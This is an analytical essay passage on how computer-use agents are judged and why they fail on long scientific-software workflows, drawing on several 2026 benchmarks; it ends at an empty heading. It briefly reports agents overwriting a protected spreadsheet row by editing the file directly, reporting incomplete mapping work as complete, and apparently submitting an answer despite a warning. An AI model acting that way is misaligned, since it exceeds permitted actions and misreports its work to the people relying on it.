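Newer models make better judges in one respect and worse ones in another. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, tested two existing judges with their original models and with GPT-5.2, then compared them with their own design, the Universal Verifier. These are the results on 140 web runs:

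| Judge | Model | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% |

With the stronger model, both older judges produced fewer false positives, but mostly because they became much stricter, which also produced more false negatives. The Universal Verifier writes its criteria from the task alone. It then selects the most relevant screenshots from the run for each criterion and gives them more weight than the agent's account. Its 1% false positive rate is probably too low, because Rosset and colleagues used this dataset while developing the design. On 106 runs labelled by outside annotators, it passed 8% of the failed runs and rejected 31% of the successful ones.

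Human labels are also imperfect. The outside annotators agreed with one another about as often as they agreed with the Universal Verifier. After reading the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always because it described a failure they had missed. Some may have deferred to a confident explanation, but the direction of the changes suggests that people also pass too many failed runs when they review long recordings.

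Unlike most web tasks, scientific tasks often can't be judged from the screen alone. *EvoWeb* (2026), a web programming benchmark, compared its model judge with human labels on 300 test executions. The judge matched the human labels on 95.0% of the 261 executions that could be judged from screenshots, but on only 38.5% of the 39 that required inspecting the running application.

Judges that can inspect the computer are more accurate. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge on OSWorld-Verified, Cui and colleagues measured 73.8% accuracy for a design given only the final screenshot and 84.7% for one given the actions and the last 15 screenshots. Their own design, which could also run commands and operate the programs, reached 92.9%. A judge for scientific software probably needs this kind of access, because it may have to open a mask or query a model's parameters.

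Judges can also misapply numerical tolerances, which a single line of code would apply correctly every time. Zhang and colleagues tested the judge of MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, which is instructed to allow an error of up to 5%. Across 500 tasks, the judge rejected values 4% off in 100 cases and accepted values 6% off in 40. It also changed its verdict on 72 tasks when given the same input twice.

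### Which scientific results are easiest to misjudge

The audits suggest where each error is likely in scientific work, though none of them measured it for graphical scientific programs.

False negatives are most likely when correct results can differ from the reference. Methods that use random numbers give slightly different answers on each run, so a checker that relies on a reference value from one run may reject a valid answer from another. A program that sorts cells into groups may number the groups differently, which changes every label in the file without changing the finding, so the checker should match the groups before comparing their members. Correct tumour outlines and speech landmarks can also differ from the reference.

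False positives are more likely when the checker reads only a summary of a large result. A simulation can have a plausible average but an impossible flow pattern. Similarly, a high overlap between segmentation masks can hide a small but important omission. If the correct liver mask contains a million voxels and the agent leaves out a lesion of 5,000, the Dice score is still 0.997. Checking the lesion separately would catch the error.

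A checker that grades analysis scripts by searching for expected function names can pass code that never runs, as in the survival task. It will also reject a valid script that uses another library.

Designers could measure much of this by altering their own reference answers, as Zhang and colleagues did, but with mistakes that scientists actually make. They could submit the right map layer in the wrong coordinate system, or the right analysis of a brain recording with two channels swapped. They would also need to submit valid alternatives, such as the same molecule in another file format, to find out how often the checker rejects good work.

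## Long workflows and the accumulation of errors

A small chance of error at each stage can make a long workflow unlikely to succeed. If a workflow has *n* stages and an agent completes each one with probability *p*, the probability of completing them all is

P = pⁿ

An agent that completes each stage 95% of the time finishes 60% of 10-stage workflows and 36% of 20-stage workflows. It would need a 96.6% success rate per stage to finish half of the 20-stage workflows.

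The formula assumes that every stage is equally difficult, that the result of one stage doesn't affect the next, and that the agent never goes back to repair a mistake. Real workflows break all three assumptions. LabOSBench shows how much this matters by testing the same model on separate stages and on whole workflows.

### Eight simulated instruments

Three of LabOSBench's eight browser-based simulators imitate microscopes that produce images: a scanning electron microscope, a transmission electron microscope and a light microscope. The other five are:

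- an X-ray diffractometer, which measures how a crystal scatters X-rays;
- an X-ray spectrometer, which identifies the elements in a sample;
- an atom probe, which removes atoms from a specimen and reconstructs their positions in three dimensions;
- a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material on a tiny scale;
- a scanning probe microscope, which traces a surface with a fine tip.

Zou and colleagues divided the eight workflows into 96 subtasks, such as pumping the air out of a chamber, setting a scan rate or saving the result. A script inside each page records when the agent completes a subtask.

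Agents took two kinds of test. In a subtask test, the simulator starts just before the chosen stage, and the agent has up to 50 steps to complete it. Some simulators have a fast-forward function for this, which marks the earlier stages as complete and sets up the interface for the next one. In a full run, the agent starts at the beginning and has to complete every required stage. A subtask test shows whether the agent can operate a particular control, while a full run also tests whether it can keep track of the procedure.

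GPT-5.5 attempted every subtask twice and every full workflow ten times. The predictions below raise its average subtask score to the power of the number of stages:

| Instrument | Stages | Average subtask score | Stages failed both times | Predicted full runs | Observed full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray spectrometer | 8 | 1.000 | 0 | 100% | 70% |
| Atom probe | 12 | 0.917 | 0 | 35% | 80% |
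| Scanning electron microscope | 12 | 0.833 | 2 | 11% | 0% |
| Scanning probe microscope | 14 | 0.786 | 3 | 3% | 0% |
| Focused ion beam | 20 | 0.650 | 7 | 0.02% | 0% |
| X-ray diffractometer | 8 | 0.625 | 3 | 2% | 60% |
| Transmission electron microscope | 10 | 0.500 | 5 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Light microscope | 12 | 0.500 | 6 | 0.02% | 0% |

Full runs succeeded 26.3% of the time on average, compared with 72.6% for subtasks. Zou and colleagues attribute the gap to "severe error accumulation". But the formula predicts a lower average, 19%, and its predictions for individual instruments are too high for some and too low for others.

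### Why the formula errs both ways

GPT-5.5 got the same result both times on 94 of the 96 subtasks. On the scanning electron microscope, it scored 0.833 because it passed ten stages both times and failed two both times, so the score doesn't mean that each stage had a 17% chance of failure. The two failures were choosing the specimen from a menu, and finding and saving a particular region of a larger image. If the model can never complete one of them, a full run can never succeed, whatever its average score.

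If stages are independent, an agent is less likely to complete a workflow when its success rate varies between stages than when every stage has the same average rate. For example, if an agent always completes one stage and always fails another, its average success rate is 50%. Two stages at that rate would give a 25% chance of completing both, but the agent's actual chance is zero.

All five workflows that GPT-5.5 never finished contain at least two stages that it failed in both subtask tests. Four of them contain a stage that none of the 12 models and agent frameworks ever completed, such as centring a laser spot on a detector or tilting the sample stage to 10 degrees. Such a stage may be very hard, or its checker may be faulty. Either way, one stage that always fails is enough to explain why GPT-5.5 never finished the workflow, without any build-up of small errors.

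Ten runs are also too few to rule out low success rates. If the true success rate on the scanning electron microscope were 11%, ten failures in a row would happen about 30% of the time.

The diffractometer result is the hardest to explain. GPT-5.5 failed three of its stages (selecting a specimen, setting the scan angles and starting the scan) in both subtask tests, yet it completed six of ten full runs. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because a stage that the model completes in 60% of full runs should fail twice in a row at most 16% of the time, and three such stages should all do so less than once in 200 tries.

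The artificial starting states are a more likely explanation for some of this. Starting a scan only requires clicking a clearly labelled button, but each of the 12 systems had exactly the same score on that stage as on setting the angles, which would be unlikely if the two tests were separate. Fast-forwarding may mark the angles as set without setting them, so that an agent that can't set them can't start the scan either. But this wouldn't explain the results for the specimen stage, which has no earlier stage to skip. The instruction or the condition for success at that stage may have differed between the two kinds of test.

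For the atom probe, the small number of subtask tests could explain much of the difference. GPT-5.5 attempted each of the 12 stages twice. It passed ten stages both times and the other two once each, and one pass in two attempts is compatible with almost any true success rate. If it passed each stage 98% of the time, it would complete 78% of full runs, close to the observed 80%. During a full run, an agent can also retry a control, and it has already seen how the panel responds.

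The X-ray spectrometer results are the best evidence in the table that errors accumulate. GPT-5.5 passed all 16 subtask tests, two for each of the eight stages, but completed only seven of ten full runs. A failure rate of 4.4% per stage would be enough to cause this, since 0.956⁸ = 0.70, and an agent with that failure rate would still pass all 16 subtask tests about half the time.

Zou and colleagues suggest that an agent which passes the subtasks but fails the full run has a problem with memory, order or recovery, while one that fails a subtask can't operate the control involved. The first inference is reasonable for the spectrometer, but the second is wrong for the diffractometer, where the model operated the same controls successfully in most full runs. It would help to repeat each subtask more times and to start some tests from states that agents had reached themselves.

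### Counting subgoals within full runs

Success rates for stages are more useful when they come from the full runs. Let pₖ be the share of runs that complete stage *k* among those that completed every earlier stage. Then

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

is exact, and it holds even if the stages are unequal or affect one another.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports data of roughly this kind for general desktop work. Its 305 tasks contain 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task, and each subgoal depends on earlier ones. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the whole run, including screenshots, and marks the subgoals that the agent completed. A task counts as complete if the agent achieves every subgoal that human annotators considered feasible.

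Claude Opus 5 completed 75.7% of the tasks and 85.6% of the subgoals. Missed subgoals cluster in the same tasks, because an agent that fails one subgoal often can't complete the later ones, and one mistake then leads to several missed subgoals. If the subgoals were independent, with an average of 9.2 per task, Claude Opus 5 would have completed only about 24% of the tasks (0.856^9.2 ≈ 0.24).

A simple chain fits the data much better. If an agent had a 97% chance of passing each subgoal and stopped at its first failure, then over nine subgoals it would complete about 76% of the tasks and 86% of the subgoals, almost exactly as Opus 5 did. GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fit this pattern. It completed about as many tasks (74.8%) but 93.1% of the subgoals, missing roughly two or three per failed task on average, compared with about five for Opus 5. It may have failed later or continued after missing a subgoal.

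The paper compares Opus 5's 75.7% with 83.4% on OSWorld, but its results section attributes the second figure only to "the top Opus model", without naming the version. The comparison is cleaner for MiniMax M3, which scored 75.2% on OSWorld and 28.9% on the new tasks. Task length is only one possible reason for that drop. The new tasks also use an average of 3.45 applications, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on unfamiliar versions of Linux. M3 completed 10.1% of those.

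The judge's errors accumulate too. It agreed with the human labels on 94.1% of subgoals. If its mistakes were spread evenly, it would misjudge at least one subgoal in about 42% of nine-subgoal tasks. The mistakes are probably clustered, so the real share should be lower, but a small gap between two models is still weak evidence that one is better. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had the highest score at 77.7%, only two points above Opus 5. The scoring rule also counts a subgoal if the agent completed it at any point, so an agent could later undo its own work and keep the credit. A check of the final state would avoid this problem.

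### How fast success falls with length

*Workflow-GYM* (2026) groups tasks by length, which allows another test of the formula. It contains 338 tasks in professional software, including programs for scientific computing and mapping. Domain experts based the tasks on their own work, wrote a procedure of 30 to 110 steps for each, and followed it in the test environment to confirm that it worked. An agent gets only the goal, has up to 400 rounds, and passes only if the final file or screen meets every requirement. Each model attempted every task three times.

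Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average success rate, 30.7%, followed by Kimi K2.6 with 29.7%. In the table below, the predictions take each model's result on the shortest tasks, assume a constant error rate per step, and use the middle of each length range:

| Steps in the experts' procedure | Tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Predicted | Kimi K2.6 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–44 | 129 | 39.3% | – | 34.6% | – |
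| 45–60 | 159 | 26.6% | 26.6% | 27.0% | 22.2% |
| 61–110 | 50 | 21.3% | 11.5% | 25.3% | 8.6% |

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, but on the longest tasks they fall much less than they would if the error rate were constant. Kimi did almost as well on the longest group of tasks as on the middle group.

The most likely reason is that tasks differ in more than length. An agent can complete a long task in a program it knows well but fail a short one if it can't find the right tool. The results from repeated attempts support this explanation. If Kimi had a 29.7% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have solved 65% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but it solved 41%. Its successes were concentrated on particular tasks, as one would expect if many failures come from a lasting lack of skill or knowledge rather than occasional slips.

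The decline is steeper in *OSWorld 2.0*, whose 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged about 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the original benchmark. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the plotted models completed any of the tasks that take a person more than 163 minutes.

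Part of this decline comes from the scoring rule. A task has 27 checkpoints on average, and the agent must pass all of them to complete it. Longer tasks probably have more checkpoints, which give the agent more chances to miss one. The best agent in the June 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. The same model scored 83.5% on the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified.

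Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for agents. The paper classes a task as easy for agents if their average partial score is above 0.7, and hard if it is below 0.3. Of the tasks that take a person less than 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. One of the paper's examples is closing a pop-up that moves around the screen, which takes a person almost no effort.

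Newer models do considerably better on these tasks. The public tracker kept by Steel.dev listed these results in late November 2026:

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial credit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's run, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI's run, offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% | Google's run, offline tasks only, best of three runs |
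| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta's run |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark authors' run |

These scores aren't strictly comparable, because the benchmark's August release changed both tasks and grading. They also depend on the step budget. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists Opus 4.7 at 20.3% partial credit with 150 steps and 49.1% with 500. Still, the rise is large enough that real progress must account for much of it. The successors of agents that completed about 20% of the tasks in June complete between 30% and 40%.

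Epoch AI charts the share of tasks completed in full, while Steel.dev ranks models by partial credit. Scoring by partial credit makes the benchmark look much closer to solved. Fable 5.1 earned more than three-quarters of the partial credit but completed fewer than half of the tasks.

### What a long workflow adds

A 300-action task differs from ten 30-action tasks because the agent has to carry information and decisions from one part to the next. The examples of mistakes in *OSWorld 2.0* come from GPT-5.5 and models of similar age, so current agents may make these mistakes less often.

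Agents commonly lose information or rely on information that is out of date. In a purchasing task, a chat message changes the rules while the agent is reading another request, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents often continued with their old plan. GPT-5.5 also edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval recorded in another program. In a reimbursement task, an agent collected the right evidence but lost exact amounts before submitting the form.

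The model may no longer be able to see information from earlier steps, because some harnesses show it only the most recent ones. An agent can write values to a file as it works, but it has to recognise early on that it will need them.

Mistakes can also stay hidden until much later. In a Blender task described in *Workflow-GYM*, the agent added a flat plane where the instructions required a cylinder. It didn't notice and kept modelling, and each later operation looked sensible by itself. The longer such a mistake goes unnoticed, the more work depends on it and has to be redone. Many similar mistakes are possible in scientific work. For example, if an agent loads the wrong specimen, the final image will be of the wrong material even if every later setting is correct.

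Other agents skipped a stage or mistook an intermediate screen for the goal. Some got stuck. In more than 100 runs, according to the paper, an agent issued the same action ten times in a row.

Agents are particularly weak at setting controls that they have to adjust by looking at the image, such as focus and alignment. In LabOSBench, GPT-5.5 scored 81.5% on subtasks that configure a measurement but only 50.0% on those that switch on and align the instrument. It never managed to focus the transmission electron microscope or centre the sample.

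*Workflow-GYM* attributes the errors to the way agents see the screen. A person dragging a slider can watch the picture and stop when it looks right, but an agent gets only one screenshot before the action and one after. In the paper's example, an agent working on a design task had to draw a line exactly 152 cm long. It drew a line, measured it, and tried again until it ran out of chances.

The paper calls this a fundamental limitation, which is probably too strong for controls that stay where the agent puts them. For example, an agent can adjust a focus slider with 100 positions by comparing screenshots and narrowing the range each time. If the image gets steadily sharper towards one position, the agent can find it in about ten observations, well within LabOSBench's limit of 50 steps. GPT-5.5 successfully adjusted the focus of the scanning electron microscope in both subtask tests. The snapshot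 problem is more serious when the screen changes by itself. In a hotel booking task in *OSWorld 2.0*, the agent correctly located the close button on a moving pop-up, but the pop-up had moved by the time the agent clicked.

Whether the agent clicked the right control is a poor test of focusing, so Zou and colleagues also measured the quality of the image. They compared it with a reference image using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for brightness values from 0 to 255 is

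PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between matching pixels. If pixels typically differ by 25.5 brightness levels, the PSNR is 20 decibels, and if they differ by 2.55, it is 40. GPT-5.5 had the highest PSNR and the highest success rate on the focusing task.

PSNR can show that one of two passing images is much closer to the reference. But it compares pixels by position, so a sharp image that has shifted slightly can score worse than a blurred one in the right place. It also doesn't directly measure whether the details needed for the analysis are visible, which a laboratory would probably want to know.

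Pumping down a chamber or running a scan takes time, and if an agent continues too soon, a control may not respond. In the atom probe workflow, nine of the 12 systems passed both tests of waiting for the experiment to finish, while Kimi K2.5 and the specialised model UI-TARS failed both. So most agents can wait when that is the whole task. Waiting during a full workflow is harder because the agent also has to remember what it was waiting for and what comes next. The simulators don't fully reproduce hardware delays, which is one reason to be careful about applying these results to real instruments.

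### Repairing mistakes and following instructions

Recovery can offset much of the accumulation. Suppose an agent passes a stage with probability *p*, and it notices and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes before continuing. Its effective success rate for the stage is then

p + (1 − p) × r

If an agent completes each stage correctly 95% of the time and repairs none of its mistakes, it finishes 36% of 20-stage workflows. If it repairs half its mistakes, its success rate per stage rises to 97.5% and it finishes 60% of them.

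Agents seem to make little use of this. *OSWorld 2.0* estimates that recovery and repair took up less than 7% of each model's activity, and it argues that more checking would bring large gains. That is plausible, but the 7% doesn't prove it, because an agent that makes few mistakes would also spend little time on repair. An agent that doesn't notice its mistakes also won't benefit from more time to fix them. Prompting agents to check their work at fixed points and measuring how many more tasks they complete would settle the question.

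More effort doesn't always help. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 took an average of 39.8 steps on each impossible subgoal it attempted, compared with 9.5 for Opus 5. But Opus 5 once took 59 steps that were unrelated to its goal. An agent with a fixed budget needs to be able to stop unproductive work as well as retry after a failure.

Long tasks might also be hard because the agent doesn't know the procedure. *Workflow-GYM* tested this by giving agents the experts' written steps:

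| Model | Goal only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 33.4% |
| Seed-2.0-lite | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 28.3% |

Step-by-step instructions helped the weaker models most, perhaps because they made those models less likely to stop early. Even with every step written out, the best model failed almost two-thirds of its attempts. Some agents skipped steps or replaced them with their own, and others clicked in the wrong place.

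Adding a video demonstration to the written steps helped a little more. On a sample of 100 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 28 with the written steps and 35 when it also received frames from a video. The gains were mostly in programs with a nearly fixed sequence of clicks, such as the statistics package JASP. The video helped less in Blender and the image editor GIMP. The model tended to repeat the demonstrated clicks even when the screen no longer matched the demonstration.

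These results matter for laboratories because most already have written protocols. A protocol would have prevented some of the tested models' failures, but most happened while the models were carrying out the steps, and a written procedure can't fix that.

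## Scores by field and the ways agents fail

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 20 of ScienceBoard's 29 biochemistry tasks from screenshots alone, but only five of the other 140. Its average of 14.58% therefore mostly reflects its skill with one program, ChimeraX. Differences this large between fields are common on scientific software, so an average score means little without the separate results.

### ScienceBoard by field

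The table gives screenshot-only results from two papers. The first two columns of scores come from *ScienceBoard*. The other two come from *TutorialGUI*, in which Fu, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks three times each with the newer model Qwen3.8-Max and with GPT-5.5. They gave GPT-5.5 a library of skills for each program.

| Field | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.8-Max | GPT-5.5 with skills |
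|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry | 29 | 68.97% | 41.38% | 60.92% | 86.21% |
| Algebra | 31 | 3.23% | 9.68% | 41.94% | 80.65% |
| Scientific writing | 16 | 6.25% | 25.00% | 29.17% | 31.25% |
| Astronomy | 33 | 6.06% | 18.18% | 22.22% | 34.34% |
| Mapping | 34 | 2.94% | 11.76% | 17.65% | 49.02% |
| Theorem proving | 26 | 0.00% | 3.85% | 10.26% | 7.69% |
| **Average over fields** | | **14.58%** | **18.31%** | **30.36%** | **48.19%** |

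Fu and colleagues also reran GPT-5.5 without the skills, and it averaged 19.92%, close to the original 18.31%. The highest average they quote is 55.23%, for ScaleCUA, an agent trained from a nine-billion-parameter model. Its developers used a different protocol, so that score isn't directly comparable with the others.

*ScienceBoard* attributes the differences in scores between fields to the typed commands that algebra and biochemistry tasks often accept, and to the crowded screens in mapping and astronomy. This explanation fits the results for agents that receive an accessibility tree better than the results for agents that receive only screenshots. Both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did worse in algebra than in astronomy when they had only screenshots.

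Agents fail partly because they have trouble locating controls. In one experiment, GPT-4o planned each step and a second model chose where to click. With GUI-Actor-7B, the best of the second models tested, the average score over four fields rose from 0.81% to 20.44%, and the biochemistry score rose from zero to 44.83%. Better clicking alone was not enough for the mapping tasks, which scored 2.94% with GUI-Actor-7B and at most 11.76% with any second model.

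Agents may also not know how to carry out an operation in an unfamiliar program. Fu and colleagues built their skill library to supply this knowledge:

1. A vision-language model reads a program's official tutorials and extracts procedures and background facts.
2. An agent carries out each procedure in the program, and the system keeps those that have the intended effect.
3. The system proposes related procedures, such as a likely next operation or an alternative setting, and tests them in the same way.

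During a task, the agent receives at most two procedures and one card of background facts. With untested procedures from the tutorials, GPT-5.5's average rose only from 19.92% to 25.85%, and its mapping score fell from 12.75% to 6.86%. Testing the procedures raised the average to 29.92%, and adding the related procedures raised it to 48.19%.

With the skill library, GPT-5.5's algebra score rose from 12.90% to 80.65%, so most of its failures there probably came from not knowing how to use KAlgebra. But Qwen3.8-Max's mapping score fell slightly with the same library, from 17.65% to 14.71%. The gains could also be smaller on real research, because ScienceBoard's tasks and the library's skills both grew out of tutorials and so match well.

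Theorem proving hardly improved with the library. Finding a proof is difficult in itself, and the interface appears to add to the difficulty. *ScienceBoard* compared proving theorems in plain text with proving them in a live code editor. The tasks were substantially harder in the editor, but the text version also used a search procedure to explore possible proofs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the editor's effect.

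The older models' successes were nearly all on easy tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, the three models that Sun and colleagues analysed by difficulty, solved none of the 28 hard tasks. Newer models may have solved some, but a higher average doesn't prove it, because GPT-5.5 with skills completed about 85 tasks per run, fewer than the 91 that the annotators rated easy.

### OSWorld-Science by field

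In the September 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest average on OSWorld-Science, followed by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth with 50.1%, and no other model scored above 32%. These are the top three models' scores overall and on some groups of tasks, including partial credit:

| Group | Tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
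| Chemistry | 43 | 44% | 39% | 6% |
| Statistics | 20 | 97% | 97% | 90% |
| Fluid dynamics in ANSYS Fluent | 14 | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| Brain recordings | 10 | 89% | 33% | 54% |
| Protein structures and NMR | 8 | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Mapping | 6 | 68% | 62% | 69% |
| Astronomy | 3 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Speech analysis | 2 | 78% | 10% | 100% |
| **All tasks** | **146** | **73.7%** | **57.9%** | **57.4%** |

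These scores can't be combined with the ScienceBoard results to form a trend. The benchmarks share no tasks or programs, and their original papers tested no model in common. ScienceBoard also gives no partial credit. The difference between GPT-5.5's 18% on one and Fable 5.1's 74% on the other could come from better models, easier tasks or more generous scoring, and the data can't separate these causes.

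### Why rankings change between fields

Opus 5 and Astra have almost the same overall average, mainly because of the chemistry tasks. Without those 43 tasks, Astra's average rises to about 79% and Opus 5's to about 66%.

Astra's chemistry score is low largely because it didn't finish the tasks. In at least 28 of its 43 chemistry runs, it left only a placeholder, such as a file with headings or compound numbers but no answers. Other GPT models did the same, usually because they ran out of steps before filling in the file. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence that they can't interpret a molecular structure. The lack of the drawing program GChemPaint may also have slowed some models. The program comes up in 76 of the 145 runs that produced no answer on the affected tasks.

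Chemistry was difficult for nearly all the models. Eight of the 12 scored about 6% or less, whereas scores in statistics ranged from about 66% to 97%. Statistics tasks rarely require a mouse, because an agent can read the data and compute the answer from a terminal.

This difference in interface matters most for four models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.7-Plus, Qwen-CUA and MiniMax M3. They scored between 67% and 79% in statistics but zero in all 56 of their Fluent runs. *OSWorld-Science* traces many of their failures to the coordinates of their clicks. The harness expects pixel positions on a screen 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high, but Gemini gave positions on a scale from 0 to 1000. In one run, it clicked (580, 377) to choose an option at (1113, 408). Converting its answer to pixels gives

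x = 580 / 1000 × 1920 ≈ 1114

y = 377 / 1000 × 1080 ≈ 407

Gemini had located the option almost exactly, but its click landed more than 500 pixels to the left. The prompt for these tasks stated the screen size, so the model didn't follow its instructions. Still, a harness that converted the coordinates would have prevented this error, and a score of zero caused by it doesn't show how well the model knows fluid dynamics.

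Stronger models sometimes made the same mistake. GPT-5.6 Luna solved all six protein-structure tasks, which it could do from a terminal. The NMR task required clicking through dialogs in Mnova, and there the model used coordinates from a smaller version of the screenshot and clicked the same empty spot beside the Install button 39 times. Across the mapping, astronomy, Fluent, and protein and NMR tasks, these coordinate errors were the main cause of lost credit in 76 of the 204 runs without full credit (37%).

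Small groups also make rankings unstable. Astra leads in speech analysis on the strength of two tasks, each attempted once.

### What 1,530 runs left behind

*OSWorld-Science* classifies runs by the state of the file or object that the checker was supposed to grade. The analysis covers 12 models on 128 tasks, which span every field except biology. GPT-5.6 Sol has no mapping runs.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
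|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 402 | 26.3% |
| No artifact | 667 | 43.6% |
| Wrong content | 400 | 26.1% |
| Invalid artifact | 33 | 2.2% |
| Ended by the harness or environment | 20 | 1.3% |
| Undetermined | 8 | 0.5% |

"No artifact" includes 84 runs that left only a placeholder. "Wrong content" includes runs that earned partial credit, so it doesn't mean everything in the file was wrong.

The most common failure was producing no answer. This happened in 667 runs, 613 of which had used up their steps or time. Claude Fable 5.1 produced no answer in about 1% of its runs, so nearly all its failures were wrong or invalid answers. Astra produced none in 25% of its runs, and five of the weaker models produced none in 60% to 78%.

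The type of failure also depends on the software. Among failed Fluent runs, 90% produced no output file, compared with only 15% in statistics, where most failed runs produced a complete file containing errors. A researcher is more likely to notice a missing file than a wrong number, so results in a field with a high completion rate may need more careful review.

Agents that ran out of budget were rarely stuck in a simple loop. Only 15% of the runs that used up their budget without producing an artifact repeated at least 30% of their replies, and most of those runs came from the two Qwen models. But this measure counts only identical actions. It doesn't catch an agent that keeps missing the same button by slightly different amounts, so the true share of unproductive repetition is probably higher.

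In 38 of the Fluent runs, the agent's actions took effect, but it used up its 100 steps without writing a report that the checker could grade. None of these runs ended while the solver was working. In eight of them, every required value was on the screen, and in some of those the agent spent its last steps recalculating or checking the values. On one task about flow in a channel, Astra finished the set-up by step 54 and then spent the remaining 46 steps checking it without pressing Calculate. Agents, which could see only their last five steps, also re-entered settings they had already made.

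Runs with wrong content often contained a small mistake in an otherwise reasonable method. In one astronomy task, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra had to measure how the brightness of an X-ray source changed over time. Both divided the number of photons by the nominal length of each time interval, but the detector had recorded for slightly less time, so their rates were about 1.3% too low. In a mapping task, an image showed four large buildings and eight small sheds. Six runs outlined mainly the large buildings and reported the task as complete. None of the eight runs that delivered outlines checked whether the outlines covered every building.

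*ScienceBoard* gives no counts like these, but it describes three typical errors. Agents guess function names, write incorrect commands, and often open the wrong file. The last error usually begins with a misplaced click, after which the agent enters data in the wrong file and may repeat the mistake several times. In scientific work, this error could be hard to notice, because an analysis of the wrong dataset can run without any warning.

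### Interaction style and success

The models work in recognisably different ways, and these differences are fairly stable from one program to another. GPT models add an explanation to fewer than 5% of their replies, while Qwen-CUA adds one to 91%. Hidden reasoning makes up 87% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's output and 11% of MiniMax M3's.

*OSWorld-Science* compared successful and unsuccessful runs by the same model in the same field and found little difference in explanation, reasoning, repetition, graphical steps or command-line use. The typical gap was at most five percentage points on every measure. A second analysis accounted for the model and the task, and no measure predicted success once the significance threshold was adjusted for testing several measures at once.

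The choice of tool may still matter in some cases. In statistics, 26 of the 240 runs used SAS Studio, RStudio or a graphical text editor, and the rest worked from the command line. Those 26 scored an average of 0.30 lower than other runs of the same model and 0.14 lower than other runs on the same task.

The lower scores came mainly from the 16 runs in which agents wrote code in a text editor. The ten runs in which they used a statistics program had a median score of 1, although ten runs are too few to rule out a difference. Agents also chose their own tools, and some may have opened an editor because they were already having trouble. Only assigning tools at random could show whether the editor itself lowered the score.

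### Two chemistry runs

Two Claude Opus 5 runs of almost the same length illustrate that the type of checking can matter more than the amount. Both agents had to convert printed chemical structures into text, and both made many checks.

In the successful run, the agent extracted the 17 lenacapavir compounds mentioned earlier. It searched the paper's text to find the right table, then enlarged the page in stages from 200 to 1,200 dots per inch. It encoded the shared scaffold once and added the 17 attached groups separately.

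Before writing the file, the agent compared the column of measurements and the footnotes with the source. It also used RDKit, a chemistry toolkit, to confirm that every structure was readable, and checked the three-dimensional arrangement at the important atoms. The run took 70 steps.

Encoding the scaffold once saved work, but if the agent had misread it, all 17 compounds would have been wrong in the same way. Comparing the compounds with one another wouldn't have revealed the error, so checking the scaffold carefully was especially valuable.

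**The archangiumide structure.** The unsuccessful run is the archangiumide reconstruction described in the introduction. The agent misread the arrangement of groups around an atom and settled on a structure only near the end of the run. Its final checks, including converting the structure to another format and back, all started from its own reading of the drawing, so they tested only whether the answer was internally consistent and could not reveal the mistake.

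The paper is somewhat inconsistent about this run. According to one figure caption, the conversion back did reveal a stereochemical mismatch. If so, the agent submitted the structure despite that warning.

A short calculation shows why a check of this kind adds no confidence. Suppose an agent's reading has an 80% chance of being correct. The chance that it is correct after passing a check is

P(correct | pass) = 0.8a / (0.8a + 0.2b)

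where *a* is the chance that a correct reading passes and *b* is the chance that an incorrect one passes. If both always pass, the answer is still 80%. If every correct reading passes but only 30% of incorrect ones do, it rises to 0.8 / 0.86, or about 93%. Repeating the first kind of check ten times would make no difference.

*OSWorld-Science* recommends that agents record their uncertainty at each such atom and compare the arrangement with the original drawing before converting the structure. This would be a better check, although it isn't fully independent if the same model reads the drawing twice. Comparing the structure with a second model's reading or a published text description of the molecule would probably catch more errors.

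The two runs are only an illustration, because the tasks differed and archangiumide may have been harder to read. But similar failures occurred in other fields, including the mapping run in which the agent measured the error only at the four points it had used for the fit.

### When an agent ignores the evidence

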